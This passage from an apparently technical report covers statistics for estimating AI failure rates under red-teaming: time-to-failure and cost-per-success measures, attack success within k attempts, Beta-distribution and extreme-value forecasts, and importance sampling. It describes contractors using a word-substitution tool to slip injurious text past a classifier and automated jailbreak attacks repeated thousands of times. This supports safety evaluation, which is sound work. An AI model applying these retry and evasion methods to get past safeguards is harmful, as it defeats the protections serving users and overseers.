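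Haldane proposed the method to control the proportional error of an estimate, not to remove a bias. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, a note from the same year, he considered someone counting blood cells of a certain type. A sample of 1,000 cells gives about 20 ± 1.3% for a common type, which is more precise than many purposes require, but 1 ± 0.31% for a rare one, which would not differ significantly from 2%. Someone who doesn't roughly know the frequency beforehand therefore can't choose a suitable sample size. Counting until a set number of the rare cells have turned up keeps the proportional error roughly constant. *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter of the Geometric Distribution*, by Lengyel, gives the standard deviation of Haldane's estimate as about p√(q/(m − 2)), so it shrinks in proportion to p. With a fixed number of trials, it shrinks only in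 proportion to √p.

The number of trials needed to reach a set number of failures is unpredictable. Five failures take 500 trials on average if p is 1% and 50,000 if p is 0.01%. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) uses Haldane's sampling method to estimate the odds, p/(1 − p), to a chosen proportional accuracy, and points out that a fixed sample size cannot achieve this for every p.

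The searches must also be independent. If a red-teamer finds a trick in the first search and reuses it in the next four, those four will be short, and the total number of trials will be closer to that of one long search than that of five ordinary ones. Haldane's formula would greatly overestimate the failure rate for a fresh tester, and the standard error would be much too small.

### Time to failure

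Human attackers rarely make clearly separate attempts, so evaluators often record how long an attack took instead. Suppose failures come at a constant rate λ per hour and a search ends at the first one, after T hours. The expected value of T is then 1/λ, the mean time to failure, so the length of a single search is an unbiased estimate of that mean.

One search does not give an unbiased estimate of the rate. Such an estimator g(T) would have to satisfy

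∫ g(t) · λe^(−λt) dt = λ for every λ > 0,

with the integral running over all t > 0. Dividing by λ leaves ∫ g(t)e^(−λt) dt = 1. As λ increases, e^(−λt) goes to zero at every positive t, and the integral goes to zero with it, so it cannot stay at 1. The obvious candidate, 1/T, has an infinite average because of the very short searches. With two or more searches, (m − 1) divided by the total time is unbiased for λ, just like Haldane's estimator.

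With separate trials, the first-trial rule is unbiased. If the trials are instead slices of an hour, then as the slices get shorter, the first slice is less likely to contain a failure, and the estimated hourly rate is larger when it does. In the limit of continuous time, no such unbiased rule exists.

A single T is an unbiased estimate of the mean time, but it can be a poor one. Its standard deviation is as large as its mean, and in 28% of searches T is less than a third of the true mean. Averaging T over m searches reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √m, so the average is consistent as well as unbiased.

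The stopping rule therefore affects which quantities have an unbiased estimator. With a fixed number of trials, 1/p has none. *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation* (Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha, 2020) shows that stopping at the m-th failure always provides one, S/m, which is the average number of trials per search. If the length of each search is limited, 1/p again has no unbiased estimator, for the same reason as with a fixed number of trials.

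Engineers face the same choice when they simulate very reliable equipment. In *On the Estimation of the Mean Time to Failure by Simulation*, Glynn, Nakayama and Tuffin (2017) compared two methods. One averages complete times to failure. The other splits the simulation into cycles, each starting with everything in working order, and divides the average time per cycle by the share of cycles that end in failure. The two estimates are identical whenever a failure has just occurred. Making failures rarer either lengthened the simulation or made its estimates less precise, depending on the stopping rule. When component failures were a hundred times rarer, simulating 100,000 complete times to failure took about 75 times as long, while the proportional variance hardly changed. With a fixed number of cycles, the computing time didn't grow, but the estimates became far noisier.

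### Timing human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured an AI system's robustness by its time to failure. The system wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier was supposed to reject any sentence that introduced an injury. Contractors looked for text that introduced an injury but that the classifier accepted. Ziegler and colleagues then retrained the classifier on such examples and measured whether new ones had become harder to find. Some contractors had a tool that suggested word substitutions and ranked them by how much they lowered the classifier's injury score.

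| Average minutes per example found (95% interval) | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Random sampling had detected no such improvement. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious snippets from the ordinary distribution. This is consistent with the times in the table, because the contractors' searches measure an adversarial failure rate. Timing the attackers could distinguish classifiers whose ordinary failure rates were too low to tell apart even with 100,000 labelled snippets.

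For the main experiment with the tool, Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time that contractors spent rewriting snippets for a classifier by the number of successful rewrites. By that formula, time spent on a snippet that a contractor never finished still counts in the total, which is the right way to handle unfinished searches. Suppose the true mean is 26 minutes, successes come at a constant rate, and every search ends after 26 minutes at the latest. About 63% of searches then succeed, and the successful ones take 11 minutes on average. Averaging only those would make the classifier look less than half as robust as it is. Dividing all the time by the number of successes gives about 26 minutes once there are many searches.

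Ziegler and colleagues collected data for 14 days rather than until they reached a set number of successes. Under that design, successes per hour is an unbiased estimate, while minutes per success is slightly too high on average. The relative bias is roughly one divided by the number of successes, so it hardly matters for the contractors' rewrites for this evaluation, which numbered 1,584 across four classifiers. It matters more for the attacks without the tool, where the interval from 31 to 67 minutes is about as wide as 25 successes would give if they came at a constant rate. The time totals may also include some idle time, because contractors had to clock in and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity.

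The design also affects what the average means when attackers differ in skill. Suppose one attacker needs 10 minutes per success and another needs 60. If both work for an hour, they produce seven successes in 120 minutes, or one every 17 minutes. If both work until they have one success each, the average is 35 minutes. Both averages are correct, but a classifier tested under one design cannot be compared with one tested under the other. Ziegler and colleagues had each contractor work on a randomly chosen classifier each day, so that every classifier received about the same amount of effort. They chose equal time because equal numbers of snippets could have biased the comparison if some contractors were relatively better against particular classifiers.

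All these times come from a particular group of attackers. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler said that the contractors relied on a handful of similar strategies and that others almost certainly existed. Many of their successes were also borderline cases of injury, partly because the definition was so broad. Researchers on the team, who used different approaches, found more blatant examples. The doubling from 13 to 26 minutes is therefore good evidence of more robustness against attacks like those used in training, but much weaker evidence of more robustness against new kinds of attack.

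### Expected cost per success

An attacker who pays for computing time cares more about cost than time. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, proposes reporting the expected cost per success. It estimates this by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful runs. A success here is a completed attack, which counts as a failure elsewhere in this report. In one of its challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In another, the success rate was 4.16% and the average cost was $40.18 per run, or $965 per success.

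The calculation is the same as for the contractors' minutes, and leaving out the unsuccessful runs would be an even bigger mistake. In the $965 challenge, the successful runs cost only $7.15 each because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while unsuccessful runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps.

If an evaluator fixes the number of runs, cost per success has no unbiased estimator, for the same reason that 1/p has none. The plug-in estimate is consistent but can be very imprecise. Irregular does not give the number of runs behind its percentages, but a rate of 4.16%, for example, would fit one success in 24 runs. The exact 95% interval for the success rate would then run from about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 per run, the corresponding interval for cost per success would run from about $190 to $38,000. An evaluator who continued until the fifth success could estimate the cost per success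 to within a factor of three in nearly all cases, but would expect to spend almost $5,000 if the true cost were $965 per success.

If no run succeeds, the estimated cost per success is infinite. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up. The rule of three then implies, with 95% confidence, that the expected cost per success is more than about a third of that amount. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. The lower bounds for these tasks are about $3,300 and 67 cents, provided there were enough runs for the rule to apply.

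Irregular applies the measure only to attackers who can retry after a failed attempt or move on to another target. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, the chance of succeeding within the first few attempts matters more than the average cost. The average is a rough guide even for attackers who can keep trying. At a 1% success rate and $1 per run, the expected cost is $100, but half of these attackers would succeed after spending $69 or less.

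### Whether the stopping rule should matter

Suppose two evaluators each record 19 passes followed by a failure. One had planned to run 20 trials, and the other to stop at the first failure. Although their data are identical, the standard methods for analyzing them differ.

| One failure, on trial 20 of 20 | Planned 20 trials | Planned to stop at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | 5% | 0% |
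| 95% upper confidence bound | 21.6% | 14.6% |
| Bayesian mean, uniform start | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Bayesian 95% point, uniform start | 20.7% | 20.7% |

Critics of unbiased estimation regard this as absurd, because the plan to stop early changed nothing about the 20 trials. The probability of one failure in 20 planned trials is 20p(1 − p)^19, and the probability that the first failure comes on trial 20 is p(1 − p)^19. The factor of 20 doesn't depend on p, so it cancels in any comparison between two possible failure rates. According to the likelihood principle, the two results are the same evidence about p, and the evaluators should draw the same conclusion. Bayesian methods follow this principle automatically if both evaluators start from the same assumptions and the decision to stop depends only on the recorded trials.

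The general recipe for unbiased estimation makes the objection sharper. Tarafdar and colleagues describe a method for any stopping rule that is certain to end. It amounts to counting the orders of passes and failures that could have led to the recorded totals, and taking the share that begin with a failure. Suppose a tester stops at the third failure or the fifth pass, whichever comes first, and ends with two failures and five passes. The last trial must have been a pass. Of the 15 possible orders, 5 begin with a failure, so the estimate is 1/3. With seven planned trials it would be 2/7. The difference comes entirely from sequences that didn't happen. (Two entries in their worked table for this rule do not follow from the recipe. For three failures with three or four passes, it gives 2/5 and 1/3.)

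Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it goes wrong over repeated use, reply that the stopping rule changes that error rate. Suppose a developer must show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than 10% of the time. If the number of trials is fixed in advance, the system passes under the exact bound with no failures in 29 trials, at most one in 46, or at most two in 61. A system that fails exactly 10% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing each of these tests. But a developer who checks after 29, 46 and 61 trials and stops at the first pass gets such a system approved 9% of the time. Every trial in the report would be genuine, and the likelihood would be the same as if the developer had planned that number of trials.

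A Bayesian can answer that the 9% applies only to systems that fail exactly 10% of the time. If the starting assumptions match the range of systems that developers submit, the calculated probability that p is below 10% will match how often this is true, whatever the stopping rule. That condition is difficult to check for a new kind of AI system. A regulator who doesn't trust the starting assumptions, and who receives reports from developers with an incentive to stop testing when the results look good, has good reason to prefer a method with a known error rate.

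A reader can accept the frequentist reply and still reject the unbiased estimate of zero. The upper bound of 14.6% also takes the stopping rule into account, and it is a sensible summary of 19 passes followed by a failure. Bayesian readers can ignore the stopping rule, but evaluators who stop early should still report it along with the number of trials, because frequentist readers need it and can't reconstruct it from the data.

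## The chance of a failure within k attempts

An attacker who can retry needs only one failure. If each attempt on a request makes the system fail with probability p, independently of the other attempts, the system withstands all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

ASR@k, where ASR stands for attack success rate, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. An attacker with a script can send 1,000 attempts at once.

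The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attacks against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that succeeded less often on a single attempt had the higher success rate within 15 attempts.

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, which is not true if an attacker learns from each refusal. For such attackers, *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a whole adaptive attack, with its own fixed budget, as one trial. The observed rate then directly estimates the chance of success within that budget, without any formula for k attempts, but each trial takes much more work.

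The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues warn. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then over 100 attempts per request it will report at least one failure on about 63% of requests, even if the system never fails.

### At least as many trials as attempts

Suppose an evaluator runs n trials on one request and records c failures. (Here c replaces K, to avoid confusion with k.) When n is at least k, a simple unbiased estimator uses only the first k trials and wastes the other n − k. It equals 1 if any of the first k trials failed and 0 otherwise, so its average is exactly the chance of a failure within k attempts.

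Averaging this rule over all orders of the trials, as with the first-trial rule, removes the waste. Any k of the n trials are equally likely to come first, so the average is the share of all groups of k trials that contain at least one failure:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) uses this subset estimator to measure how often at least one of k programs written by a model works. The estimator depends on the data only through c, so it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator, for the same reason that K/n does for p.

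The plug-in estimator is 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, the chance of getting at least one failure in k random draws, with replacement, from the recorded trials. These draws can repeat a trial, so they miss the failures more often than a group of k different trials does. With ten trials, five attempts and one failure, half of all groups of five contain the failed trial, so the subset estimate is 0.50, while the plug-in estimate is 0.41.

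The next table compares the three estimators for ten trials and five attempts when p = 0.1. The true value is 0.410.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five trials only | 0.410 | 0.492 | 0.242 |
| Subset estimator | 0.410 | 0.327 | 0.107 |
| Plug-in | 0.349 | 0.286 | 0.086 |

On a single request, the plug-in estimator has the smallest mean squared error despite its bias. But evaluators usually average over many requests, which changes the ranking. Averaging partly cancels chance errors but not the plug-in estimator's bias, because the formula bends downwards and makes the estimate too low on average for every request with p strictly between 0 and 1. If all requests have p = 0.1, the subset estimator has the smaller mean squared error with seven or more requests. With 164 requests, the number of programming problems in the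 test by Chen and colleagues, its typical error is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the plug-in estimator.

Both estimators are consistent as the number of trials per request grows. If the evaluator instead adds requests and keeps ten trials on each, the average subset estimate converges to the true average because each estimate is unbiased, while the average plug-in estimate converges to 0.349 in this example. This gives the evaluator a practical reason to want an unbiased estimator.

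### Fewer trials than attempts

An evaluator who can run only 100 trials per request may want to know the chance of a failure within 1,000 attempts. The subset estimator can't be used here, because it requires choosing 1,000 trials out of 100. No unbiased estimator exists when the number of trials n is smaller than k.

To see why, let T(x) be the estimate that an estimator assigns to a sequence x of n outcomes. A sequence with c failures has probability p^c(1 − p)^(n−c), so the average estimate is

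Σ T(x) · p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), with the sum running over all 2^n sequences.

Multiplying out the brackets turns each term into a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so the sum also has degree at most n. The estimand, 1 − (1 − p)^k, has degree exactly k, because the coefficient of p^k is 1 or −1. Polynomials that are equal at every p have the same coefficients, so the sum cannot match the estimand at every p when k is larger than n.

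The smallest example is one trial and two attempts. The estimand, 2p − p², is a curve, but the average of any estimator based on one trial is a straight line in p. The best such line is p + 1/8, which is never more than 12.5 percentage points off. To get this average, the evaluator would have to report 12.5% after a pass and 112.5% after a failure.

The plug-in estimator is still consistent, but it can be very inaccurate when trials are few. For a request with p = 0.1%, the true chance of a failure within 1,000 attempts is 63%. With 100 trials per evaluation, 90% of evaluations have no failures, and the plug-in estimate is zero. In the other evaluations the estimate is almost 100%, because even one failure in 100 trials gives an estimated rate of 1%. The average estimate is under 10%.

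An upper confidence bound remains available. Putting the 95% bound on p after n clean trials into the formula for k attempts gives

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

When k equals n, this bound is 95%. To bring it down to 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 trials without a failure for every attempt the attacker can make, or about 58,000 trials per request against an attacker with 1,000 attempts. Few evaluators can run that many trials, so researchers have looked for assumptions that let them use data from many requests in one forecast.

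### Requests of unequal difficulty

Requests usually differ in how easily they produce a failure. Suppose half the requests in a test set have p = 0 and the other half have p = 0.2. Within ten attempts, requests in the first half never produce a failure, and each request in the second half produces at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89. The average ASR@10 is therefore 0.45.

An evaluator might instead pool all the trials, find that 10% of them failed, and compute 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. Pooling gives too high a figure for the average request whenever requests have different failure rates. More trials or requests won't correct this, because the pooled estimate converges to 0.65. The plug-in estimator applied to each request separately gives too low a figure, averaging 0.38 in this example with ten trials per request. The subset estimator applied to each request averages 0.45.

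Differences in difficulty between problems can greatly affect the chance of success within k attempts. In Chen and colleagues' programming test, the model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. If every problem had been equally hard, any single-sample rate above 5% would have led to more than 99% within 100 samples.

Pooling gives the right answer for a different attacker, one who picks a new request at random for each attempt and accepts a failure on any of them. This attacker's chance of a failure within ten attempts is 0.65. Evaluators should therefore state whether the k attempts all go to one request or are spread over many.

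Pooled rates also depend on how the evaluator divides the trials among cases. *Cortex* distinguishes the failure rate over all attempts from the average of each case's failure rate. The two can differ when some cases get more attempts than others. If one case fails on its only attempt and another has no failures in 99 attempts, the rate over all attempts is 1%, but the average across cases is 50%.

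Differences between requests also limit what an evaluator can learn from a few trials on each. Consider two test sets.

- In the first, half the requests have p = 0 and half have p = 0.2.
- In the second, 80% of the requests have p = 0.05 and 20% have p = 0.3.

Suppose the evaluator runs each request twice. In both sets, 82% of requests are expected to show no failure, 16% one failure and 2% two. Even with a million requests, the evaluator couldn't tell the sets apart. Yet within 100 attempts, an attacker breaks 50% of the requests in the first set and more than 99% in the second. No estimator based on two trials per request can converge to the right answer for both.

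Only the averages of p, p², ..., p^n across requests can be estimated from n trials per request, while ASR@k depends on the averages up to p^k, so the trials don't fully determine ASR@k when k exceeds n. This ambiguity shrinks fast as n grows. With 100 trials each on an unlimited number of requests, it would be negligible at 1,000 attempts. But test sets often have only one or two hundred requests, and estimators that make no further assumptions are then far too noisy. The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution of p across requests.

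### Forecasting with a Beta distribution

Feng and colleagues assume that the failure rates of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1),

and its mean is α/(α + β). The parameter α governs how many requests have rates close to zero. The smaller it is, the more requests are almost unbreakable. Feng and colleagues call their method SABER.

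Under this assumption, the share of requests that withstand k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over the Beta distribution, which works out as

Γ(α + β)Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + k)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. For large k this is close to a constant times k^(−α). Roughly speaking, the requests still unbroken after k attempts are those with p below about 1/k, and under a Beta distribution the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to (1/k)^α.

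*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same power law for repeated attempts at reasoning problems and contrasts it with exponential decline. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, requests fail on 9% of attempts on average. About 26% of requests get through 100 attempts without a failure, and 11% get through 1,000. If every request had the same 9% failure rate, only 0.007% would get through 100.

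To find α and β, the evaluator runs n trials on each request and counts the failures. The Beta assumption implies a probability for each possible count:

C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β), where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b).

The evaluator fits α and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that maximize the product of these probabilities over all requests. This fit treats the failure rate of a request with no failures in 100 trials as unknown but probably low, whereas fitting the distribution to the observed rates c/n would treat it as exactly zero.

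The evaluator could now put α and β into the formula for k attempts. Feng and colleagues usually got better results by starting from the observed ASR@n, the share of requests that failed at least once in n trials. The power law then has to supply only the change from n to k. Dividing its value at k by its value at n cancels the constant, which leaves the anchored formula:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/k)^α.

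Suppose 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and the fitted α is 0.4. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.40. That share falls from 40% to 16%, so the forecast is that 1,000 attempts will break 84% of the requests. Changing α by 0.1 moves this forecast by only a few points, but it has a much larger effect on the estimated number of attempts needed to break 95% of the requests.

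| α | Forecast ASR@1,000 | Attempts needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 102,400 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 18,100 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 6,400 |

With 159 requests, α = 0.4 and β = 4, the standard error of the fitted α is roughly 0.04, so the table covers a bit more than the usual 95% range for sampling error. Feng and colleagues' confidence interval for the anchored formula reflects only this uncertainty in α and treats ASR@n as known. This is reasonable for a fixed list of requests with many trials on each, but the interval is too narrow if the list is a sample from a larger population. An ASR@100 of 60% from 159 sampled requests has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, which adds about 1.5 points of uncertainty to the forecast at 1,000 attempts.

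### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They used all twelve combinations of three automated attackers, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges. For each combination, they ran every request 10,000 times to establish the true ASR@1,000. They then drew 100 of those trials per request, made a forecast from them, and repeated the draw five times.

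The abstract gives a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for a baseline. The introduction gives 1.25 and 12.04, and the discussion of another chart gives 1.8 and 9.4. The 1.66 figure is the best supported because it matches the average of the twelve errors in the main results table.

The baseline applies the plug-in formula to each request and averages the results. With 100 trials and 1,000 attempts, any request that has failed at least once gets an estimate above 99.99%, and any request that hasn't failed gets zero. The baseline is therefore almost exactly the share of requests that failed within the first 100 trials, as if no other request would fail later. Its error of 12 points is how much the attacks gained, on average, between 100 and 1,000 attempts. SABER's lower error shows that it forecasts most of this gain, but doesn't show that a Beta distribution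 is better than another sensible model.

In one combination with GPT-4.1-mini, the baseline gave 63.4%, SABER 74.3% and the full data 75.2%. SABER's largest error was also on GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%. Some of the other combinations were easy to predict because nearly every request failed within 1,000 attempts. In the six combinations where the true value was below 95%, the average error was 2.5 points for SABER and 17.3 for the baseline.

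Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact to two decimals. The average signed error was −1.4 points, so most of the 1.66-point error comes from a general tendency to underestimate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to future work. An evaluator using the method for a safety decision would need to allow for the underestimation.

Smaller evaluations were only slightly less accurate. With 50 trials per request, the average error at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points, and with 200 it was 1.3. Fitting the model to 80 of the 159 requests raised the error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and fitting it to 40 raised it to 2.9. When Feng and colleagues ran about 8,000 trials in total, 200 on each of 40 requests gave about the same error as 50 on each of 159. In one combination, ten trials per request gave a forecast of 93.1% for ASR@50, and the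 true value was 93.3%.

Feng and colleagues also forecast the number of attempts needed to reach 95%, using 200 trials per request. In three combinations the forecasts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These forecasts extend to at most about two and a half times the number of trials. At the distances in the table above, the answer varies sixteenfold with α, so nobody could expect such accuracy.

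### What the forecasts converge to

If failure rates follow a Beta distribution, the fitted α converges to the true α as the number of requests grows, even if the number of trials per request stays fixed. The anchored formula then has only a small error, which comes from approximating with a power law. For α = 0.4 and β = 4, that error is about 0.1 percentage points when forecasting from 100 to 1,000 attempts.

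If the rates don't follow a Beta distribution, adding requests makes the forecast more precise but doesn't make it converge to the true value. The 60% at 100 attempts in the earlier example is consistent with very different true values at 1,000 attempts. If the remaining 40% of requests can never fail, the value is still 60%. If 34% of requests fail on the first attempt and the other 66% each fail on 0.5% of attempts, the value is 99.6%.

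Failure counts would reveal differences this large, but they are much less informative about requests that hardly ever fail. Over 100 trials, a request with p = 0.01% shows no failure 99% of the time, so it usually looks the same as a request with p = 0. Within 10,000 attempts, it fails at least once with probability 63%. A forecast for 10,000 attempts therefore depends on how many requests of each kind there are, and the fitted Beta distribution estimates these numbers by extrapolating from requests that fail more often.

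Feng and colleagues checked the Beta assumption with goodness-of-fit tests. Nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The marginal one had the largest forecast error, 6.1 points, while the two that failed had errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points. A pass is weak evidence, since 159 requests may be too few to reveal a poor fit near zero. They also describe an extension in which a share π of requests can never fail, so that ASR@k levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. It is also hard to estimate π, because a limited number of trials can't distinguish requests that never fail from those that fail very rarely.

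Anchoring the forecast to the observed ASR@n limits the error from a wrong model. As n approaches k, the factor (n/k)^α approaches 1 and the formula returns the observed ASR@n, which requires no assumption about the distribution. A forecast for k = 2n therefore relies on the Beta assumption much less than a forecast for k = 1000n.

### Spending more trials on the hardest requests

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, earlier fitted the same model by maximum likelihood. They use the fitted distribution without anchoring and choose trials differently, giving each new trial to the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. A success is a solved problem or a successful attack. Problems with success rates of 25% and 75% are both almost certain to succeed within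 1,000 attempts, so new trials are more useful on problems that have not yet succeeded.

This method is an alternative to fitting a straight line to estimates of ASR@k on logarithmic scales, which had been the most common way to forecast. Fitting the line treats the estimates for different k as separate data points with equal errors, but they come from the same trials and their errors differ greatly. For one problem with p = 0.1 and ten trials, the variance of the subset estimate is 0.009 at k = 1 and 0.227 at k = 10. Forecasts from the line often exceeded 100%. On data from mathematics, programming and attack tests, the Beta fit came closest overall to the results of 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, which were taken as the truth.

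Simulations by Kazdan and colleagues show how much the forecasts' accuracy depends on the model. In one, the rates of 64 problems were spread evenly between 0 and 1, following a Beta distribution with α = β = 1. With only four trials per problem on average, the typical forecast error at 1,000 attempts was about 0.4 percentage points, and choosing the trials by difficulty reduced it to about 0.2. In another simulation, half the problems had a rate of 0.3 and half could never succeed. When every problem got the same number of trials, the fit treated impossible problems as hard but solvable, and the forecasts were too high and improved slowly with more data. Giving more trials to the hardest problems helped a lot.

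Kazdan and colleagues also prove that, as the number of trials on a fixed set of problems grows without limit, the fit converges to the Beta distribution closest to the true rates in the sense of maximum likelihood. They note that the resulting forecast need not equal the true value. With that many trials, the evaluator doesn't need a model, because the plug-in estimator applied to each problem is consistent. The Beta fit is worth using when trials are few.

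Maximum likelihood is not unbiased in general, though they say in passing that it is. Here no estimator can be unbiased if every problem gets fewer than k trials, even under the Beta assumption. Under that assumption, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is a fraction whose denominator contains the factor α + β + k − 1. The average of an estimator based on n trials per problem can contain such factors only up to α + β + n − 1, so when n is less than k, the two can't be equal for all α and β.

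The Beta model fitted poorly in a test on a related problem. *PROBE* (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly to search for software bugs and recorded which findings came up again. One AI model produced 15,233 distinct findings in five runs and another produced 7,472 in ten. For both, the data overwhelmingly rejected a Beta distribution of reporting probabilities, and the fitted first parameter, which plays the role of α, ended at the lowest value allowed. There were more very rare findings than any Beta distribution could account for. A model with an unlimited supply of ever rarer findings fitted acceptably.

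The result shows that a two-parameter curve can fail at the rare end of the distribution, which long forecasts depend on. It doesn't refute SABER, because bug searches differ from attacks on a fixed list of requests. In a bug search, nobody knows in advance how many bugs there are to find.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

SABER and the method of Kazdan and colleagues forecast repeated attempts on a known list. A developer about to release a model faces another version of the problem, in which users send a very large number of different requests, perhaps once each. If request i produces a failure with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

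1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts this quantity and the largest pᵢ among the requests. Much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the paper models only the upper end of the distribution. It converts each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which this relation is approximately linear.

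Suppose one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so the value falls by a third when requests become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the value is 3.1 for one request in 10,000, a failure probability of 4.6%, and 2.0 for one in 100,000, a probability of about 13%. The evaluator can make these forecasts without having seen a request that risky.

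Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a log-normal curve to all the requests. For the chance of at least one failure, forecasts from 1,000 requests had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20. These errors are large partly because many of the probabilities were extremely small. They are hard to compare with SABER's errors, which are in percentage points, mostly for true values above 70%.

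The forecasts of the largest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues call both methods biased because an unbiased method should be too low half the time. That condition describes a median-unbiased estimator, which can still be wrong on average, especially when its errors span several powers of ten. For an evaluator worried about missing danger, the method that is too low less often is preferable under either definition of bias.

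The method needs a failure probability for every request in the evaluation, including requests that almost never fail. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated trials by calculating the probability of one specific output directly from the model, which misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they ran each request 100 or 500 times and looked for a keyword in the answers. They included only topics where none of the first 100 requests had a probability of 0.5 or more. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the largest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases. The main practical obstacle is the number of trials required. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes to reduce it by importance sampling, which concentrates trials where failures are likely.

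Like the Beta forecasts, this approach assumes the future resembles the evaluation. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of requests from the same source and note that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who use earlier responses to plan the next attempt. The failure probability can rise from one attempt to the next for such an attacker, so a forecast based on independent attempts may be far too low.

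## Using a failure predictor to choose the trials

A system that fails once in 1,000 trials will usually show no failures in 100. An evaluator who has some idea which inputs are risky can run most of the trials on those inputs. The observed failure rate will then be higher than the rate in ordinary use, so the evaluator has to correct it. Importance sampling does this by weighting each failure.

Suppose a system fails on 10% of risky inputs and never on others, and 1% of inputs in ordinary use are risky. Its failure rate in ordinary use is then 0.1%. The evaluator runs 100 trials, half of them on risky inputs, and sees five failures. Risky inputs are 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as 1/50, or 0.02, of a failure. The estimate is 5 × 0.02/100, or 0.1%. With 100 ordinary trials, the evaluator would have seen no failures 90% of the time.

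### The estimator and the square-root rule

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The failure rate is p = Σ P(x)f(x). The importance-sampling estimator from n trials is

(1/n) Σ W(xᵢ)Xᵢ, where W(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

The average of each term is

Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x) = Σ P(x)f(x) = p,

so the estimator is unbiased. The cancellation works only if Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x)f(x) is. In other words, the test must be able to draw every ordinary input that can cause a failure, although it may leave out harmless ones. Under the same condition, the law of large numbers makes the estimator consistent. A probability of one in a trillion is enough to satisfy the condition, which is why it offers little protection in a small evaluation.

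The variance of the estimator is

(1/n)[Σ P(x)²f(x)/Q(x) − p²].

Since the values of Q(x) add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the sum in the brackets is at least (Σ P(x)√f(x))². It reaches this minimum when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). An input that is 100 times as likely to fail as another should therefore be only 10 times as overrepresented in the test.

Suppose 90% of inputs in ordinary use are easy and 10% are hard, and the system fails on 0.01% of trials with easy inputs and 1% of trials with hard ones.

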